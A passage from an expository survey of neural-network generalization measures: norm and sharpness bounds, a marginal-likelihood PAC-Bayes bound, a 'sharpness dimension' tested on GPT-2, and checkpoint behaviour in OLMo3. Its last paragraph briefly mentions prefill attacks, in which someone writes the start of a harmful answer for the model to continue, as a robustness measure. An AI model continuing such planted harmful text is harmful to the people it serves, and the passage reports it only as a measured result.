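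The score also depends on which formula is used for a measure. Squaring any measure would double its score without changing how it ranks networks. Similarly, the product of spectral norms and its root always give the same ranking for networks of one architecture trained on the same amount of data, but the typical ratio is about 10²⁸ for the product and 2.4 for the root. The product's large ratio is therefore weak evidence that it ranks networks worse than other measures do, though the 2019 comparison provides better evidence of that. A fairer test of ranking would compare the variation among networks with equal test errors to the variation among networks with different ones.

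### The marginal-likelihood bound

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020. It does not use the trained weights. Instead, it depends on the probability P(S) that a network with random weights would label all n training examples correctly. For problems with two classes, the bound is

−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

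Here ε is the test error of a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data. Functions that random weights produce more often are more likely to be drawn. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the draw of the function.

This is a PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights. The prior is the distribution of functions that random weights produce. The posterior keeps only the functions that fit the training data and divides their probabilities by P(S), the *marginal likelihood*, so they sum to 1. The divergence between the two is therefore ln(1/P(S)), which is the first term of the bound.

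Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and δ and γ are both 0.05. If random weights produced every labeling equally often, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 50.1 percent, which is no better than guessing. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 10 percent, P(S) must be at least about 10⁻⁴⁵¹, which is still tiny but about 10²⁵⁵⁹ times as large as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound is therefore small only if random weights are much more likely to produce the kind of pattern that the true labels follow.

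Researchers cannot estimate such a probability by trying random weights, so they approximate it with a *Gaussian process*, which models the outputs of a random network with infinitely wide layers.

In the audit, the bound was not vacuous, and it rose with the share of random labels and with the difficulty of the data set. Zhang and Louis also tested it by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling every image in the same way does not make the task harder. The test error stayed near 3 percent and the bound at 14.2 percent. Shuffling each image in a different random way destroys the pattern, and this raised the error to almost 50 percent and the bound to 53.2 percent.

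A ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, so even shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes the task harder. This shuffle raised the test error from about 2 to about 5 percent and the bound from 10.1 to 17.0 percent. The path norm was useless here because it ranged from 0.016 to more than 3,000 depending on the optimizer and the stopping rule.

The bound is so stable because it doesn't depend on how a network was trained. In the 2019 comparison, it would have had the same value for networks that differed only in batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimizer or weight decay. It could have distinguished networks only by depth and width, two of the seven hyperparameters, so even perfect rankings on those would have given it a Psi of at most 2/7, or 0.29, compared with 0.52 for magnitude-aware sharpness.

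The bound also cannot account for *feature learning*, in which training adapts the network's inner layers to the data, because the Gaussian process describes a network whose features are fixed in advance. The bound therefore helps explain why a given architecture learns some data more easily than other data, but not why one trained network is better than another.

### Objections to the audit

One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but object to measures that change greatly while the predictions and test error stay essentially the same. The runs with a growing learning rate are a clear example, since their predictions are identical. The comparison between Adam and SGD is less clear, because two networks with equal test error can still make different mistakes or have different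 margins.

A path norm that changes a millionfold while test error stays constant is unreliable for ranking networks trained in different ways. This weakens the case for the path norm, because researchers defend it as a way to rank networks when its bound is vacuous. The result does not contradict any theorem, since a network with high complexity may still generalize well.

Zhang and Louis also tested newer measures that correct for scale by adjusting for the margin, the size of the weights or the starting point, and still found reversed trends. These corrections seem to help to different degrees. In their table, magnitude-aware sharpness was fairly stable at equal test error, while distance from initialization was among the least stable measures.

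The marginal-likelihood bound may be an unfair standard. It applies to a randomly drawn function rather than the deployed network, and Gaussian processes may describe modern networks poorly when training uses heavy data augmentation or depends on feature learning. Zhang and Louis reply that they use the bound as a point of comparison, not a final theory, and recommend repeating the audit wherever the Gaussian process is a poor model. They ask anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it changes with the optimizer, learning rate, harder data and continued training.

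### What is left to rank in language models

All these experiments used image classifiers trained for many passes over their data. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. In a single pass, every batch is new, so the generalization gap is close to zero, and differences between models' gaps are mostly noise that no complexity measure could predict.

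Training loss alone ranks the models in nearly the same order as test loss. A complexity measure can add information only when models train on a small amount of text repeated often enough to cause overfitting, or when they have similar losses but perform differently on new kinds of tasks.

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of about two million words from Wikipedia. The model has 124 million parameters, or roughly 60 per word of training data, so it is overparameterized, unlike compute-optimal models.

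Their measure addresses a weakness of ordinary sharpness, which describes a single point. At high learning rates, training often keeps moving within a limited region instead of settling at a point. If the learning rate is η and the loss has curvature λ in some direction, a gradient step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by |1 − ηλ|. When ηλ is above 2, the displacement grows.

The *sharpness dimension* combines these factors for all directions. Their logarithms are added from largest to smallest for as long as the sum stays at or above zero. The dimension is the number of logarithms added, plus the final sum divided by the absolute value of the next logarithm. With factors of 1.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the first three logarithms add up to 0.077, and the fourth, −0.693, would make the sum negative. The dimension is therefore 3 + 0.077/0.693, or about 3.1.

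Tuci and colleagues prove a bound on the largest generalization gap in the region where training ends up. Apart from other terms, the bound grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the number of training examples. A direction with no curvature has a factor of 1 and adds a full unit to the dimension. Most directions in a large network have almost no curvature, so the dimension can be a large share of the parameter count, and the bound can be very loose. As with the norm bounds, its practical value then depends on how well it ranks models.

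The GPT-2 experiments varied the learning rate and batch size with two versions of SGD, and also the weight decay with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the generalization gap across the three optimizers. Ordinary sharpness was unreliable, and with AdamW it had a strong negative correlation with the gap. This agrees with the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues for vision transformers and BERT.

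The evidence is still limited. The experiments covered only 25 combinations of settings for each version of SGD and 36 for AdamW. The learning rate appears in the formula for the sharpness dimension and was also one of the settings varied, so part of the correlation could come from the learning rate alone. The results also depended on the estimation method, and smoothed estimates of the curvature did best.

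In an earlier test in the same paper, on a five-layer network for MNIST, the best measure depended on the coefficient used. The sharpness dimension had the highest Kendall's tau, but a measure based on the shape of the training path did slightly better on the average of the granulated coefficients.

### Checkpoints with the same loss and different behaviour

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, examined how openly published language models perform on new kinds of tasks, using checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of training. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose correct answer breaks the pattern. A model can either continue the pattern or do the arithmetic.

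The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 got 81 percent of these problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and results on common benchmarks were stable throughout. Similar jumps occurred in tests of sentiment classification, common misconceptions and trick questions. The training loss cannot explain these differences, so a complexity measure that tracked them would provide information that the loss does not.

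Wen and colleagues tested several measures. Some are based on the effective rank of the model's internal signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary across questions. Others are based on how large the gradients are, how concentrated they are in one direction, or how similar they are across questions. For each measure and layer, they calculated the correlation across checkpoints with the probability of correct answers, then selected the layer with the strongest correlation.

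The correlations, averaged over 14 data sets, ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 by the same procedure, because the best of many layers will correlate fairly well by chance. Correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 on some data sets disappeared on others. The same measure could also have a strong positive correlation in one layer and a strong negative one in another. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have either a high or a low effective rank, which contradicts the idea that simpler solutions always generalize better.

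Wen and colleagues also computed these measures on the test questions themselves, which gave the measures an advantage that a complexity measure should not have. However, the experiment does not test the classical theory, because generalization bounds concern new examples from the training distribution, and the prompts were designed to differ from ordinary text by encouraging the model to follow a misleading pattern.

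Small behavioural tests were more useful for choosing between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues used their test suite to pick a checkpoint that did well, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of training, and one that did badly, taken after 4.9 trillion. They then gave both the same further training in mathematics. The better checkpoint scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 29.8 percent.

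After general training that included some safety examples, the better checkpoint generalized better than the final one. It was also more robust to attacks in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53 percent against 21 percent). Like a validation set, the suite ranks models by their behavior on held-out questions, without measuring their complexity.
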